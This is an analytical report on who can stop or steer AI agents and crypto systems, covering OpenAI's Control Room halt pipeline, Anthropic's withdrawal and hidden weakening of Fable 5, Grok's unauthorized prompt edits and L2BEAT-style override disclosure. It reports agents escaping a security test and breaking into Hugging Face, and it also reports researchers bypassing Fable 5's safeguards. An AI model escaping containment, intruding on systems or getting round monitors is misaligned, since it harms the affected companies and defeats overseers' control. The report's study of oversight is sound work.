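Meta defended the program as a way to avoid wrongly removing posts that many people would see. Software that checks millions of posts a day will make mistakes, so a second review is a sensible safeguard. But the Oversight Board concluded in December 2022 that the program seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. It also found that reviews took more than five days on average, so most of a harmful post's audience might have seen it before the review ended.

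The board made 32 recommendations, and in 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 26 of them fully or in part. Meta declined to label the protected accounts publicly, so users still cannot tell whether a post stayed up because the software missed it or because cross-check delayed its removal. In January 2025 Meta cut back automatic enforcement against less serious violations. With fewer automatic removals to review, cross-check may now intervene less often, so older counts of its decisions are a poor guide to its present use.

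## Where override power sits in an AI agent system

Anyone can look up a smart contract's address and trace the admin role from there to find out who controls it. An AI agent has no equivalent starting point, because it depends on several organizations, each of which can interrupt or change a different part of it. Perez (2026) warned in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere.

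### An order for 60 chairs

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to buy office supplies. A software company, the deployer, built the agent around another company's model and runs it on rented cloud computers. At 2 pm the agent orders 60 chairs for $12,000. The supplier will charge the firm's saved card when the chairs ship the next morning. The agent has also hired a delivery company's agent and authorized it to spend $800. At 2:05 the manager notices that the firm needed only 6 chairs.

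The manager presses "stop", and the buying agent halts. But the supplier already has the order and still plans to ship the chairs. The delivery agent runs on another company's computers and keeps booking a truck. If the manager blocks the card, the charge may fail, but the firm could still owe the money. To undo the mistake, the manager has to cancel the order with the supplier and the booking with the delivery company.

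Stopping the buying agent first could make it harder to cancel the order and stop the delivery agent. If only the buying agent has the order number and can instruct the delivery agent, the manager has to track both down by hand. A better stop button would make the buying agent cancel its orders and stop its helper agents before shutting down. That takes longer, and it relies on an agent that has just made a serious mistake.

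The manager is only one of several parties who could intervene:

| Who | What they can stop or change | How fast | What others see | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Cut off the model, replace it or filter requests | Seconds to hours | Errors after a cut-off, perhaps nothing after a change | The order and the delivery agent, and the buying agent too if the deployer switches models |
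| Cloud host | Shut down the computers behind the model or the agent | Minutes, once staff act | An outage with no obvious cause | Everything on other companies' computers |
| Deployer | Stop the agent, or change its instructions, tools or model | Usually at once | Whatever the deployer chooses to display | The order and the delivery agent |
| Providers of tools, payments and logins | Refuse one kind of action, such as a payment | At once for most new requests | A refusal, often without a reason | Everything that does not need that provider |
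| User | Stop the agent, cancel the order, block the card | As soon as the user notices | The companies the user contacts | Anything the user forgets to cancel |
| State | Order any of the others to act | Hours, in one case in 2026 | Whatever the government or the company announces | Anything the recipient of the order does not control |

### Developers and their halt systems

A developer has the most direct control over a model that runs on its own computers. In November 2026 OpenAI described a system that stops the models it is training or testing. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

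1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model at work.
2. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay arises because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to shorten it, but the 35 seconds are only the last part of the response:

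time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in that time. A slow response could therefore take about half an hour, and the 35 seconds would be 2% of that. The attackers who emptied Drift made their withdrawals in 12 minutes.

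If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. An attacker who disabled it could therefore halt OpenAI's research but could not use the failure to keep a dangerous model running. OpenAI has accepted a greater risk of unnecessary stoppages in return for this protection.

Control Room blocks the model's next output, but a program the model has already started on another machine may keep running without it, so it is important to contain the model beforehand. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, training runs have no internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

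The 35-second limit does not apply to ChatGPT or to agents that customers build. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has other ways to take its public services offline. A customer who wants to know how fast OpenAI could stop a purchasing agent would need a separate figure.

Developers have much less power over a copy of a model that somebody else runs. If they publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model whatever the developers later decide.

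In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed in court about how much control a developer keeps over a model the military is using. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable its model, Claude, or change its behaviour during an operation. In March, Anthropic executive Thiyagu Ramasamy said in a sworn declaration that the company had no remote kill switch and could update the military's version only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. Both sides could be partly right, because Anthropic may be unable to interrupt an operation but still decide how the next version behaves, and the military would come to depend on that version.

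### Hosts, deployers and providers

A cloud host can stop an agent even without access to the agent's instructions. After a power failure at one data centre, OpenAI could not move all its databases to another region by itself because the move required manual work by its cloud provider. Service fully recovered only when the provider restored the region. The outage was an accident rather than an override, but OpenAI had to wait for a company that most of its customers had never dealt with.

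Customers may not learn which company that is. During another outage, BTW Media reported, OpenAI said it was working with a "downstream infrastructure provider" but had not named it. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a host suspended an account or a machine broke.

Deployers can usually stop their own agents at once, but their controls may depend on the developer's software. In October 2025, a fault at OpenAI affected businesses and schools that manage ChatGPT for their staff and students for about 21 hours. According to IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025), a copy of the status notice, features including Agent, Search and Memory were missing for some and "unexpectedly enabled even when toggled off" for others. Administrators who had switched agents off had no reason to check whether any were running.

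Providers of tools, payments and logins can refuse an agent without knowing who runs it. Perez describes a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and reached the internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect itself before OpenAI knew anything was wrong, but it had no power over what the agents did elsewhere.

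A provider's refusal can also take effect later than its customers expect. Some login credentials stay valid until they expire, often for an hour, because services accept them without checking with the issuer each time. OpenAI's 35-second delay has a similar cause. In the example, blocking the card would stop new charges but might not stop a payment that the bank had already approved.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

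Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would withdraw both models from every customer.

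The order was aimed at particular users and did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The only control that could immediately satisfy the order applied to everyone, so Americans lost access to the models too.

According to a user's log published by the programmer Willison (2026), access through Anthropic's API, the connection that other companies' software uses, ended at 9:59 pm. The shutdown had taken 4 hours and 38 minutes from the time the order arrived. A deployer could keep an agent running by switching it to one of Anthropic's other models, which stayed available. An agent without such a fallback would have stopped partway through its work, and any orders it had placed would have stayed in force.

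Users learned the cause because Anthropic announced it. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). But Perez noted in October that the order remained unpublished and its legal basis unstated, so outsiders could not check what it required or whether Anthropic had read it correctly.

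Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed the government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. That is a strong objection if the tests were fair, but Anthropic ran them itself and wanted its product back on sale.

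Access returned in stages:

- On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations.
- On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models.
- On 1 July Fable 5 became available again worldwide, 19 days after the withdrawal.

The service came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to check requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The order to stop the model therefore led to a lasting change in what the model would do for its users.

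A government can also influence a release without issuing an order. Perez reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in the same month at the government's request, under voluntary agreements. A delay is easier to keep quiet than a withdrawal because an unreleased model has no users to notice its absence.

### Steering is easier to hide than stopping

Everyone who relies on an agent can see that it has stopped, even if they don't know why. Somebody who steers an agent changes what it does while it keeps working. There are three common ways to do this:

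- change the instructions that the agent receives with every task
- send its requests to a different model
- filter or rewrite particular requests or answers

Suppose the deployer of the purchasing agent adds an instruction to prefer suppliers that pay the deployer a commission. The manager asks for 6 chairs and gets them, but at a price 8% higher than the best available. Nothing looks wrong to the manager, who would have to know which supplier the agent would otherwise have chosen to detect the change.

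Steering is also a normal part of running an agent, because every deployer has to write instructions for it. A filter that follows published rules is an ordinary part of the system, and users can take it into account. The filter works as an override when somebody can use it to change the agent's behaviour outside the rules users know about. The manager might accept the commission if the deployer disclosed it, perhaps in return for a cheaper service.

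### What Fable 5's users were told

Fable 5 launched with a visible form of steering and a hidden one. Anthropic described the visible form in its launch post. Classifiers would screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer those requests, and users would be "informed whenever this occurs". Anthropic expected the older model to step in during fewer than 5% of sessions.

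The hidden safeguards applied to people developing advanced AI models. Willison quotes the original system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make its answers less useful by rewriting the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or using a slightly retrained version. A researcher could receive a weakened answer and assume it was the best the model could produce.

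*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed the practice, but only in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. In its launch post, Anthropic did not mention the practice and said that Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5 in sessions without a switch to Opus. The hidden safeguard never switched to Opus, so that claim was wrong for the people the safeguard affected. This is close to the third degree of concealment, in which technical documents disclose a power and the publicity implies that it does not exist. Even someone who had read the whole system card could not tell which answers Anthropic had weakened.

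Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, it would affect at least 30% of their requests:

0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%

AI developers probably send more requests than most customers, which would lower the share. But the figure for all traffic is weak evidence of how the safeguard affected its targets.

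Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up AI development at companies with weaker safety measures. It also had a practical reason for hiding the safeguard. According to a statement quoted by Willison, a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. This is a real advantage, but a serious drawback is that people caught by mistake may build on bad advice without ever learning why it was bad. If a visible filter had blocked them, they could have complained or used another model.

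Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, whom Goldman quotes, raised a different objection, that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while weakening it for competitors who tried to do the same. Even if the company's motive was safety, its power over its rivals' work also served its commercial interests.

Anthropic apologized a day after the launch and promised to make the safeguard visible by sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other categories. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the switch on 11 June. Such fallbacks later became a regular feature. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 also redirects some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 did.

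A developer's notice may not reach the person using an agent. Anthropic tells API customers which classifier blocked a request and labels any automatic retry on Opus 4.8, but these customers are often deployers, who can choose whether to pass the information on. Deployers can also set up a switch to another model themselves. When Fable 5 returned, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) advised customers of Vercel, which relays requests to many models, to set up fallbacks so that blocked requests would still get an answer. A weaker model might then choose the supplier for the manager buying chairs without the manager knowing, even though Anthropic and Vercel had both been open with the deployer.

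### Who changed Grok's instructions?

In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said somebody had changed the bot's instructions without authorization early on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process, and told it to give a particular answer on a political topic. Three months earlier, users had found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed it on an employee who had not asked for approval.

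In both explanations, an individual was to blame, but that also means one person could change what Grok told millions of people. Users noticed the May change only because it was clumsy. A subtler instruction that affected only relevant questions could have lasted much longer.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised stricter reviews and a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Publication soon proved useful. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, outsiders could see that xAI had recently told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI said that an update had activated outdated code, which stayed in use for about 16 hours and made Grok echo extremist posts by users.

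However, readers of a published instruction file have to trust that the company is running the same text. The file also doesn't show what the model learned in training, or whether other software alters requests and answers. Code outside the model partly caused the July failure, so the instructions alone could not have explained it.

### Crypto agents and the people behind them

Some agents are even described as having nobody in control. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own X account, became famous in 2024 when the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin and the price of a cryptocurrency it promoted soared. A language model wrote its posts, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, decided which ones to publish and controlled its money. Although he said so openly, many people still described the bot as an independent AI millionaire.

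Control can also sit in an administrative tool hidden from the public. In March 2025 someone took 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000, from a wallet belonging to aixbt, an agent that posts about crypto markets. Its maintainer said the attacker had broken into the agent's dashboard and queued two replies that made it send the money. Whoever controlled the dashboard could tell the agent what to do, without having to manipulate the model. Before the theft, the account's followers had little way of knowing the dashboard existed.

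### What sealed hardware can prove

Sealed hardware is an attempt to replace the owner's word with evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that encrypts a program's memory, so that even the owner of the computer should not be able to read or alter it. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed report that identifies the code it has loaded. An outsider checks it in three steps:

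1. Compute the fingerprint of the published source code, once compiled.
2. Compare it with the fingerprint in the attestation.
3. Check that the signature traces back to a key belonging to the processor's maker.

If the program creates a wallet's private key inside the hardware's protected area and never releases it, its developers can show that they do not have the key. In October 2024 the AI company Nous Research and Flashbots, an Ethereum research group, tried this with an agent that had a wallet and an account on X. The agent changed the account's password from inside the protected area, which locked its creators out of the account.

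This is much better evidence than a promise. It would have exposed Multichain's arrangement, where one person could log in to all the servers that supposedly shared a key. But the attestation covers only the code inside the processor, and that code may give somebody an override. If the code accepts new instructions or updates from its developer, the attestation proves that the developer has an override. Readers still have to inspect the code, as they would with an upgradeable smart contract.

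The model often runs outside the protected area. Large models need expensive hardware, so a small sealed program may send its requests to a model company. That company can refuse the requests, switch models or change the answers. In the purchasing example, the deployer could prove that it had no access to the card, while the model supplier influenced every spending decision. Running the model in sealed hardware too would close this gap, but it would cost more and require access to the model's weights.

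The owner of the hardware can still switch it off or block its internet connection. X could have suspended the Nous agent's account at any time, regardless of what the agent's creators could prove about the password. An attestation can show that the owner cannot read or use a key, but not that the agent will keep running.

Everyone who checks an attestation also trusts the processor's maker. Whoever holds the maker's signing keys could vouch for a fake environment, and a design flaw could expose many agents at once. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They connected a device to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from protected programs on recent Intel and AMD processors. The Intel keys included some that let them forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which most strangers lack. But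 a dishonest cloud host has that access, and so does an owner who keeps the server at home, even though such proofs are supposed to exclude owners.

### Who could stop Bittensor

Networks such as Bittensor try to avoid dependence on one model supplier. Bittensor uses its own token, TAO, to pay independent participants for running AI models and other services, and other participants score their work. If one supplier refuses a request, another may accept it.

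But the payments run on a blockchain, and in 2024 control of that blockchain was much more concentrated than the supply of models. That July, thieves took about $8 million in TAO from users who had installed a malicious version of Bittensor's software. The Opentensor Foundation, which developed the network and ran the computers that validated its transactions, responded by putting the chain into "safe mode". The chain kept producing blocks but processed no transactions, so no one, including the thieves, could move TAO.

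The halt probably limited the theft, and the foundation announced it openly. The halt also affected every user, including those whose wallets were safe. Participants could have kept their models running on their own machines, but they could not move the tokens they had earned until the foundation lifted the halt. An agent using Bittensor could therefore choose among many model suppliers but still depend on one organization to pay them.

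## What honest disclosure of override power would contain

Few companies tell users in one place who can stop or change an AI agent. Outsiders have documented this more fully for layer 2 blockchains, which L2BEAT rates by how much power people keep over them.

### What L2BEAT's stages require

The ratings cover rollups, which are layer 2s that publish their data on Ethereum and use a proof system there to check their results. L2BEAT's general guide, *The Stages Framework* (2025), describes Stage 0 as full control by a few entities and Stage 2 as full control by code, with Stage 1 in between. An L2BEAT forum post with the same title gives the exact rules.

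| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security council | No requirement | At least 8 members, 75% of whom must agree, with public names or pseudonyms | May act only on errors that the contracts themselves detect |
| Upgrades by the council | No limit | Immediate | Immediate, but only for those errors |
| Upgrades by anyone else | No limit | 7-day exit window | 30-day exit window, even after a DAO vote |
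| Who can challenge a false result | At least 5 outsiders | At least 5 outsiders | Anyone |

Bugs aside, nobody should be able to permanently block withdrawals from a Stage 1 rollup, or approve a false withdrawal, without controlling at least 75% of its council. Stage 1 still allows the council to replace the contracts immediately, so Arbitrum kept that rating after taking a thief's ether in April 2026.

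L2BEAT counts organizations instead of addresses. Suppose a council has 12 addresses and needs nine signatures, or 75%. If one company holds five of the addresses and seven other members hold one each, the council has only eight members. The company and any four others can provide nine signatures, so five of the eight members (62.5%) are enough, and the council fails the 75% test.

The stages measure decentralization and do not cover the risk of bugs. L2BEAT warns that a team could easily release a very unsafe Stage 2 project, for example by using contracts that nobody has properly audited.

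### How a rating can fall

A project can lose its rating by changing who holds its overrides. On 1 June 2026 Scroll, a layer 2, replaced an independent 9-of-12 council with a 3-of-4 multisig run by its own team. L2BEAT's *Scroll* records that the project's rating dropped to Stage 0. Users no longer have an exit window, because the team can upgrade the contracts instantly.

Scroll's *Governance Update* argued that the council cost too much for how little the project used it. The post gave the new multisig's address but not its signers or how many of them had to agree. Delegates asked for both, and asked why token holders would not vote. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) objects that the usual seven-day delay was too short for a change that gave one team sole power over upgrades, and says at least 30 days would have been preferable. Users who disliked the new arrangement needed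 that time before the change took effect, because afterwards the team could change the contracts without warning.

Ratings can also change because L2BEAT changes its rules. After it tightened its definitions in June 2025, only 26 of 136 projects still counted as layer 2s and eight had reached Stage 1, according to Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest*. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* later proposed that the Stage 1 guarantees should hold even if a council never acted again. That would have downgraded Starknet, where any three of 12 council members are supposed to keep the chain running if its operator fails. L2BEAT doubted they could set up the necessary computers in time. A reply in *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, on the Starknet community forum, argued that the new test belonged in Stage 2 and that the strictest rules should move to a new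 Stage 3. Starknet's supporters have an interest in its rating, but frequent changes to a label's definition do make it harder to compare projects over time.

L2BEAT has loosened a rule too. Some rollups treat a result as correct unless somebody proves it false within a challenge period. In April 2026 L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* cut the minimum period for Stage 1 from seven days to five. Arbitrum's period was already 6 days and 8 hours, because its developers had assumed a new Ethereum block every 13 seconds and the interval later fell to 12. L2BEAT left Arbitrum at Stage 1 while it considered the change, so anyone who relied on the label alone would have assumed a full seven days.

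The stages can also leave out smaller powers. While Scroll still had its council, the team used a separate multisig to raise two fee multipliers over six days, and users paid far too much. L2BEAT wrote that the council was formally responsible for protecting users from such manipulation but had not been assigned to monitor fees and lacked the tools to do so.

Even so, ratings influence what projects do. Arbitrum's DAO approved a *Security Council Improvement Proposal* to avoid falling back to Stage 0. But L2BEAT is involved with the projects it rates. It votes in Arbitrum's DAO, and its researchers once found a mistake in an upgrade that Scroll's council was checking.

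### Terms, audits and reports after the event

A user who wants more than a rating can read terms of service, audit reports and accounts of past interventions. The terms come first, and buyers can learn from a clause like Circle's "Blocked Addresses" that the issuer can freeze tokens. But a company usually writes such clauses to stay free to decide later, so a buyer who read Circle's terms would still not have known whether Circle would act within an hour of a theft or wait for a court.

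An audit report describes a contract's code on a particular date. If the contract is upgradeable, the report may soon describe code that no longer runs. Even a current report may leave out who holds the keys.

The Arbitrum Foundation's report on the council's action of 24 May 2026 is a good model for describing an override after its use. It gives the timeline and explains the flaw, what an attacker could have done with it, and why the council went ahead without an outside audit. The new code added only a check that rejected one particular message. The foundation promised a permanent fix in a later upgrade but gave no date, so readers could not tell how long the temporary measure would last.

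Keeping a complete record is hard. L2BEAT's page on Scroll lists the last upgrade as more than eight months ago, but a log further down the page records that Scroll replaced the contract that checks its proofs on 28 September 2026. Both entries are accurate because the first counts only changes to proxies. A user who read only the first would have missed a change that L2BEAT classed as critical.

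### What AI companies disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of AI agents, but it covers far fewer systems. It describes 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, 13 business platforms and five agents that worked mainly in a browser. The researchers read the companies' published documentation and tried some demos, but did not test whether the controls worked.

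They found that:

- 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them
- four ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n
- five offered a "watch mode" for following important actions live
- 12 had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached a limit
- four had a system card about the agent itself, as opposed to the model behind it

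The four agents counted as lacking a stop control are those with no documented one, so some may have an undocumented button. The count may also give too much credit to documented controls, which can be crude. Some business platforms let a customer stop all of its agents at once but not individual ones. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The sample leaves out small projects and agents built for a single field, such as law.

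The published findings on control mostly cover what users can approve, watch or stop. They would not show whether a deployer had told an agent to favour certain suppliers or a developer was weakening some answers. System cards and published instructions can reveal some of these powers, but Anthropic's disclosure of its hidden safeguard was easy to miss, and Grok's instruction file showed only one kind of steering.

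EU law requires some disclosure, but little of it concerns overrides. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must give deployers instructions that cover human oversight and any changes it has planned in advance. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves it to December 2027 at the latest for such systems. An agent that buys chairs would probably not count as high-risk. The Act's separate requirement for a "stop" button, which Perez discusses, covers whether the power exists, not whether users know about it.

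Article 50 has applied more widely since 2 August 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It has no matching rule for a service like Nate's, where customers thought they were dealing with software but a person was doing the work.

### Why a project might deny having control

A project that admits to an override may take on legal duties that it could avoid by denying control. In 2021, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, advised governments that people with "control or sufficient influence" over a service may have to follow the same rules as an ordinary crypto business, even if the service is called decentralized. EU crypto law, known as MiCA, exempts services that run in a "fully decentralised manner" without an intermediary. The phrase comes from an introductory recital,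 and the law does not define it. A project can therefore claim the exemption without meeting a precise test, but admitting that it has an admin key could undermine the claim.

The US Congress has been considering a similar distinction in the CLARITY Act, a bill to regulate crypto markets. Under the September text, quoted in The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026), a trading protocol would be "non-decentralized" if a person, or a group acting together, could "control or materially alter" how it works, even through an informal understanding. Such a protocol would have to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

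The House passed a version of the CLARITY Act in 2025, but the bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) gives the result as 49 to 50. The bill is still pending but will lapse on 3 January 2027, according to Daodu's *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?* (2026). EconoTimes' *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (2026) reports that two House Democrats have suggested a new version could follow in 2027.

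Whoever drafts that version will face the same incentive problem. Under the July text, summarized in the U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026), the company behind a token could stop making disclosures to the SEC by certifying that its managerial efforts had ended. If the company secretly kept an upgrade key, a false certificate would end the disclosures that might have exposed the key.

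Other parts of the bill reward openness. Emergency cybersecurity powers would not count as coordinated control if they were defined in advance, transparent, limited and not dominated by one party. Arbitrum's elected council would probably meet the last condition but have more trouble with the first, because Arbitrum had published no criteria for taking a thief's assets. The bill would also protect stablecoin issuers from private lawsuits over short, good-faith holds on suspicious transactions. In return, issuers would have to notify customers as appropriate and keep records of each hold for three years.

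Stablecoin issuers already have less reason to hide their power to freeze tokens, because the GENIUS Act requires them to have it. Other companies may win customers and avoid regulation by claiming that their systems are autonomous, but they also take a legal risk. The SEC sued Rari's founders over such a claim.

### An override register

An override register is a public list with one entry for every override. The format is this reference's own synthesis. It combines permission lists like L2BEAT's with reports of each use like Arbitrum's, and adds details that neither usually includes. Each entry has ten fields:

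- power: what the holder can do
- scope: which users, assets or functions it affects
- holder: who has the power, and how many people must agree
- trigger: the circumstances in which they may use it
- delay: how long they must wait before it takes effect
- notice: when and how users find out
- log of uses: every past use, with the reason
- appeal: how an affected person can challenge it
- expiry: when the power, or the effect of using it, ends
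- last test: when somebody last tried it, and what happened

The first field has to cover what an override makes possible as well as the functions already in the code. In November 2025, Bybit's researchers put Arbitrum among the 19 chains that would need small changes before they could freeze funds, according to the list in Protos. Five months later, Arbitrum's council made such a change to freeze a thief's ether. The entry "can upgrade contracts" would have been true, but users would have learned much more from "can move assets out of any account."

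Either a power or its effects can expire. On Optimism, another layer 2, a foundation can pause the chain without the council's 10 signatures. According to L2BEAT, the pause ends automatically after six months, and the foundation cannot repeat it without the council's approval.

A test shows whether a power works as quickly as its holders expect. Arbitrum's council once completed a repair in about two hours, but L2BEAT estimates that its actions take at least 24 hours on average. A user who knew only the faster figure would expect too much protection.

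The table below is a register for the purchasing agent that ordered 60 chairs. All the details are invented.

| Field | Customer's stop button | Deployer's emergency stop | Change of instructions | Change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Halt the agent and try to cancel its open orders | Halt agents and block new orders | Change how the agent chooses, including which suppliers it prefers | Filter requests, use a weaker model or cut off access |
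| Scope | One customer | All customers | All customers | Every product that uses the model |
| Holder | Any manager at the customer | Two of five senior staff at the deployer | Product team, plus one reviewer | Model developer; number of people unknown |
| Trigger | Any reason | Suspected theft, a serious fault or a court order | Product updates and commission deals | Developer's usage rules or a government order |
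| Delay | None | None | 7 days, except for security fixes | None |
| Notice | On screen, with a list of orders it could not cancel | Email within an hour | Email 7 days ahead, with the old and new wording | Label on each affected order; email after a cut-off |
| Log of uses | 41 last quarter, visible to each customer | 2 since launch, public | 9 since launch, public | 1 cut-off since launch; 312 orders affected by filters last quarter |
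| Appeal | Not applicable | Named contact, with a reply in one working day | Customer may leave without a fee | Deployer forwards complaints; no promised reply |
| Expiry | When the account closes | Each stop ends after 24 hours unless two staff renew it | Commission deals end after a year | None |
| Last test | 3 November: agent halted in 8 seconds, but its delivery agent ran for 14 more minutes | 12 October: all agents halted in 40 seconds | 20 October: notice reached 96% of customers | None found |

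The most useful entries are unflattering. A manager who reads the entry on the delivery agent knows to call the delivery company after pressing "stop". Anyone comparing prices can also see the commission deals and the date they end.

The last column shows how a deployer can be honest about powers it does not hold. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" when they had confirmed that something did not exist. The register uses the same distinction. The model developer's power has no expiry date, but the deployer does not know whether anybody has tested the cut-off.

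With these entries public, the deployer could not fairly advertise the agent as "fully autonomous". An accurate description would be:

> This system orders office supplies worth up to $15,000 without asking you. Both you and we can stop it, but some orders may still arrive after that. We can change which suppliers it prefers, and the company that makes its AI model can restrict or withdraw the model. Our staff completed 2% of orders last quarter.

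The final sentence gives the intervention rate, which a list of overrides would leave out. For a shorter version in an advertisement, the deployer could write "orders without asking you each time", which the register supports.

### Would a register help attackers?

A project can disclose that an override power exists without revealing everything about how its holders operate it. Users need to know that nine of 12 people can replace a contract immediately, but not which devices those people use, when they travel or how they confirm a request. Drift's attackers spent months getting to know its contributors, so a public list of keyholders could clearly help a thief.

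*Security Council*, a page from the layer 2 Base, lists the council's members with their countries, addresses and terms but withholds which individual signs for each organization. The council of Taiko, another layer 2, encrypts emergency proposals until it carries them out, so an attacker cannot read about a flaw before it is repaired. L2BEAT approves of the idea but found that Taiko's members had poor tools for checking the encrypted proposals. Encryption can therefore also make it harder for honest signers to spot a bad proposal.

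L2BEAT also reports that nobody has yet tricked or hacked a security council, even though many members are publicly known. That is true only of the layer 2 councils it studies, because attackers deceived two members of Drift's security council. With so few councils, the record is weak evidence that naming members is safe. If a project has good reason to keep the names private, an auditor could confirm that different people hold the keys.

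The model developer's filters need a similar compromise. The developer can withhold the exact patterns a filter detects, since publishing them would help people evade it. The developer can still disclose the filter's purpose, what it does to an answer and how often it does so.

### Would anyone read it?

Most customers would not read a table with 40 entries, and a large company might need hundreds. Customers could still benefit if all the tables used the same fields, because journalists, insurers and comparison sites could read them on customers' behalf. Few of Arbitrum's users have probably studied L2BEAT's rules, but Arbitrum's DAO changed the council to keep a good L2BEAT rating.

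A short label works best when readers can also see the full entry, because a label can leave out a lot, as Arbitrum's challenge period and Scroll's fee multipliers show. Companies could also alert users when an entry changes, so that users don't have to compare long lists. An alert about the new multisig would have been more important to Scroll's users than anything else on the page.

### Who checks that the list is true?

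On a blockchain, anyone with the skill can check parts of a register against the code. The contracts show what an address can do and how long it must wait before doing it, and the chain keeps a record of past upgrades. L2BEAT used such records to track Scroll's changes. But the chain can't show whether 12 addresses belong to 12 people. Scroll kept the list matching council members to addresses in internal documents, so outsiders could count signatures without knowing whose they were. The code also doesn't record the reasons for an action or how appeals are handled.

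Customers have to take the company's word for nearly every entry about an AI agent. They can time how long the stop button takes to work, but they cannot see who else has access to the agent's instructions or whether the log is complete. Staufer and colleagues found outside safety testing for only three of the 30 agents, and such tests don't necessarily cover access to overrides.

An auditor would need access to the deployer's systems. The audit should begin with the accounts and software that can change the agent, because checking only the listed powers would not reveal unlisted ones. The auditor could then use each override on a test customer, see whether the promised notice arrives, and compare the public log with internal records. The model developer would need a separate audit, because the deployer cannot give access to the developer's systems.

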